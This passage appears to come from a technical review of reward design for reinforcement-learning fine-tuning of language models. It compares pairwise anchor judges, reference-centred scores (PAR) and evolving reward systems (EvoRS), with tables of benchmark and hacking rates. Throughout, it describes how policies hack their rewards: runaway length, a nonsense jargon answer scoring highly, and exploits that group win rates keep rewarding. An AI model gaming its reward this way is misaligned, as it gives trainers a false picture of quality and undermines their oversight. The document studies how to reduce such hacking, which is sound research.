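The pairwise judge was more accurate than the other judge by 3.7 points on familiar data and 3.5 on unfamiliar prompts. If pairwise comparison were especially resistant to change, that lead should have grown. Both judges also did better on the unfamiliar prompts, so that test was probably easier. More importantly, unfamiliar prompts are a different kind of change from a policy that outperforms its reference answers.

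In training, a 70-billion-parameter model scored 52.3 on an internal benchmark with the pairwise method and 50.9 with ordinary proximal policy optimization (PPO), GRPO's predecessor. On outside benchmarks, it gained 4.0 points on KOR-Bench, a reasoning test, and 3.0 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but lost 1.5 on a coding test. Xu and colleagues credit the reasoning gains mainly to less reward hacking. The benchmark results fit that explanation but don't measure hacking.

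They regard the fading signal as protection. When an answer beats its anchor by a wide margin, further gains hardly change the reward, so the policy gets little from exploiting the judge further on that prompt. This protection comes from the logistic function, and their formula gives the same saturation when a scoring model rates the two answers separately. It is therefore not much of an argument for pairwise judging in particular.

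Xu and colleagues tested how good an anchor should be. They drew several answers from the model that training started from, used a scoring model to pick the best or worst as the anchor, and trained a smaller policy against each choice. The values in the middle column below are calculated rather than measured. They assume that the scoring model and the pairwise judge agree perfectly, in which case a fresh answer from the same model beats the best of $n$ with probability $1/(n+1)$.

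| Anchor | Calculated chance of winning at the start | Final benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 5 | 83% | 40.1 |
| A single answer | 50% | 39.2 |
| Best of 5 | 17% | 40.7 |
| Best of 10 | 9% | 41.1 |
| Best of 30 | 3% | 41.7 |
| Best of 50 | 2% | 41.2 |

A single answer was the worst anchor, although the slope alone would predict it to be the best, because the policy starts where small improvements count most. A better anchor leaves more room for improvement, so the policy can spend more of its training on the steep part of the curve. The starting win rates were also probably closer to 50% than those in the table, since two judges seldom agree perfectly. Xu and colleagues add that single answers vary in quality from prompt to prompt, which changes what a win means.

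The decline after the best of 30 is small and may be due to chance. The paper's explanation is that as the number of candidates grows, the highest-scoring answer is more likely to be one that the scoring model has overrated. If so, reference answers can contain exploits before training begins.

### Scores centred on a reference

A trainer can use a reference without showing the judge two answers. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, take the scores of a preference reward model and compute

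$$r = \sigma\big(R(x,y) - R(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where $y_{\text{ref}}$ is an answer from the model that training started from. They call this method Preference as Reward, or PAR. The reward starts near 0.5, where the curve is steepest, and levels off below 1. By default PAR averages over ten references per prompt, although one worked about as well.

DeepSeek-V3 compared answers from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with PPO with the starting model's answers. The win rates below are adjusted for length.

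| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench score | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0 | 4.56 | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1 | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Score clipped around its running average | 0.0 | 1.26 | 3,096 |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 5.06 | 1,207 |

The policy trained on raw scores ended up far worse than its reference while its scores kept rising. One such policy, when asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, strung technical and aerospace terms together into nonsense. The PAR policy outperformed its reference and kept a high win rate through a second pass over the data, while the rescaled version declined during that pass. So a policy can outperform a fixed reference under absolute scoring without collapsing.

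The reference seems to do more than limit the reward. A sigmoid of the raw score, without subtracting a reference score, is also bounded but did substantially worse than PAR with one reference. *Echo-N1* (2025), a project on companion chatbots, also tested reference answers with a scoring model and concluded that they were necessary. It discards prompts on which the policy already scores high with little variation, which keeps training focused on prompts where the reference is still useful.

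Fu and colleagues also checked whether the reward model's implied chance of winning matched DeepSeek-V3's verdicts. The two moved together until the implied chance reached about 0.8, then the relationship weakened. The slope of PAR's sigmoid at 0.8 is still 0.16, well over half its peak, so PAR only gradually reduces the policy's incentive to push into the range where the reward model is less reliable.

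PAR helped less with GRPO than with PPO. An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy hacked its reward with both PAR and raw scores, and its win rate ended near 0.62 with PAR and 0.52 with raw scores. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy showed no sustained hacking, and its win rate was slightly higher with raw scores (0.84) than with PAR (0.81). Fu and colleagues think PAR mainly stabilizes PPO's reward-predicting network, which GRPO doesn't have.

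GRPO's normalization offers another explanation. The table shows what the sigmoid does to two groups of four answers that have all passed the reference.

| Leads over the reference | Advantages from raw scores | Advantages with PAR |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 6 | −1.07, −0.53, 0, +1.60 | −1.58, −0.10, +0.61, +1.06 |
| 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | −1.38, −0.40, +0.49, +1.30 |

PAR reduces the outlier's advantage in the first group. In the second, the sigmoid compresses the rewards into a range of less than 0.005, but dividing by the standard deviation spreads them out again. When a group's scores are close together, PAR barely changes the advantages, however far the policy's scores exceed those of its reference answers.

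### Why a group never falls behind

Win rates within a group don't have this problem, because the opponents improve along with the policy. But these win rates also keep rewarding exploits.

Suppose an exploit adds $d$ to an answer's chance of beating an equally good answer without it, and a share $k$ of the policy's answers already contain it. Pairs in which both answers or neither have the exploit are even. The expected win rates are

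$$w_{\text{with}} = \tfrac12 + (1-k)\,d, \qquad w_{\text{without}} = \tfrac12 - k\,d$$

and the difference is $d$, whatever the value of $k$. If $d$ is 0.2, answers with the exploit win 68% of comparisons and the others 48% when the exploit is rare ($k = 0.1$). When it is common ($k = 0.9$), the figures are 52% and 32%. The exploit has become ordinary, but leaving it out costs as much as before.

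An exploit that is either present or absent stops spreading once every answer has it, but an exploit of degree, such as length, can keep growing. Suppose a judge comparing the policy's answers with each other slightly prefers one that is 10% longer. A 220-word answer has the advantage when the average is 200 words, and a 2,200-word answer has it when the average is 2,000. Against a fixed 200-word reference, a 2,000-word answer might already win nearly every time, so another 200 words would barely increase its reward. A bounded score also stops rewarding length once answers reach the maximum score, but scores just below the maximum can still differ by a hundredth of a point, and GRPO magnifies those differences.

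This argument follows from the definition of a win rate, and none of the experiments described here tests it. It assumes that the judge's preference stays the same as answers get longer, but a real judge may eventually penalize very long answers. In the experiments on answer length, comparison produced the longest summaries but not the longest stories, so runaway growth is not inevitable. The argument also applies to real improvements: if clearer explanations beat the others in their group more often, they keep that advantage however good the policy becomes, long after comparison with a fixed reference would have stopped rewarding clarity.

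### Replacing references and revising the reward

Taking new references from the current policy can restore a fading signal. If the policy wins 90% of comparisons with its old references, new ones bring its win rate back to about 50%, and the slope rises from 0.09 to 0.25. Jia and colleagues take this approach to its limit by drawing a new reference from every group.

But new references also contain the policy's current habits. If 90% of its answers include an exploit, about 90% of the new references will too, and an honest answer will be at a disadvantage against those. It wouldn't have this disadvantage against an old reference without the exploit, so trainers who update their references have a reason to keep some old ones for measuring progress.

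*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) keeps the references but updates the judge. The judge learns to distinguish the policy's recent answers from human-written ones, and the policy earns more reward the more its answers resemble the human ones. Without updates, the judge might keep rewarding cues that no longer separate the two. Training stops improving the policy once the judge can't distinguish the policy's answers from the human ones.

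*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) revises the entire reward system every five training steps. A designer model, GPT-5.4, checks recent answers and their scores for exploits, failures the criteria miss, and scores that have bunched together. It proposes several changes, such as rewording a criterion, replacing a score with a checklist, or adding a penalty. *EvoRS* tests each proposal on the same recent answers and adopts the best one, or none if the current version does better. A Qwen3.5-27B judge scores the policy's answers one at a time.

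Every method used GRPO and the same judge model to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on writing and on role-play. The hacking rate is the percentage of answers that show any of several bad habits defined before the comparison.

| Reward | Writing quality | Hacking in writing | Role-play quality | Hacking in role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 54.9 | 7.7 | 60.9 | 6.1 |
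| One fixed rubric per task | 56.3 | 13.8 | 59.9 | 7.4 |
| A fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 14.7 | 60.0 | 8.5 |
| Criteria added from the policy's current answers | 56.2 | 11.0 | 59.6 | 9.6 |
| Criteria built from comparisons (*Open Rubric System*) | 56.4 | 10.1 | 58.6 | 8.8 |
| Reward system revised during training (*EvoRS*) | 57.0 | 6.5 | 65.7 | 5.3 |

Only the revised reward system lowered hacking below the untrained policy's level. Its lead in writing quality was small, but in role-play it was the only method that improved on the untrained policy. Comparing answers led to less hacking than the fixed rubrics in writing but slightly more in role-play, where it also had the lowest quality.

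The designer is a strong model, so its knowledge could account for much of the benefit. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a new policy using the final version of the reward system from the start. That policy scored only 56.3 in writing and 60.6 in role-play, although its reward included everything the designer had added. Revisions seem to work because they address the policy's habits at the time. The hacking rates may still be underestimates, since they rely on a list of known bad habits and would miss new ones.

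An absolute reward can also lose its signal when there is no reference to outperform. Li and colleagues trained a policy with a fixed rubric for each prompt, then scored its writing with both a checklist and a finer score. After 120 steps, all the answers in a group received the same checklist mark 53% of the time, up from 19% for the untrained policy. With the finer score, the share of such groups fell from 50% to 34%. The answers had fewer checklist items left to fail, but the finer score still had room to separate them.

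None of these studies compares the two formats on policies that have outperformed the same reference answers. Fu and colleagues' policies outperformed their references under absolute scoring, while Xu and colleagues trained against anchors with a pairwise judge. The two studies used different models, data and benchmarks, so their results can't show which format works better once a policy outperforms its reference.
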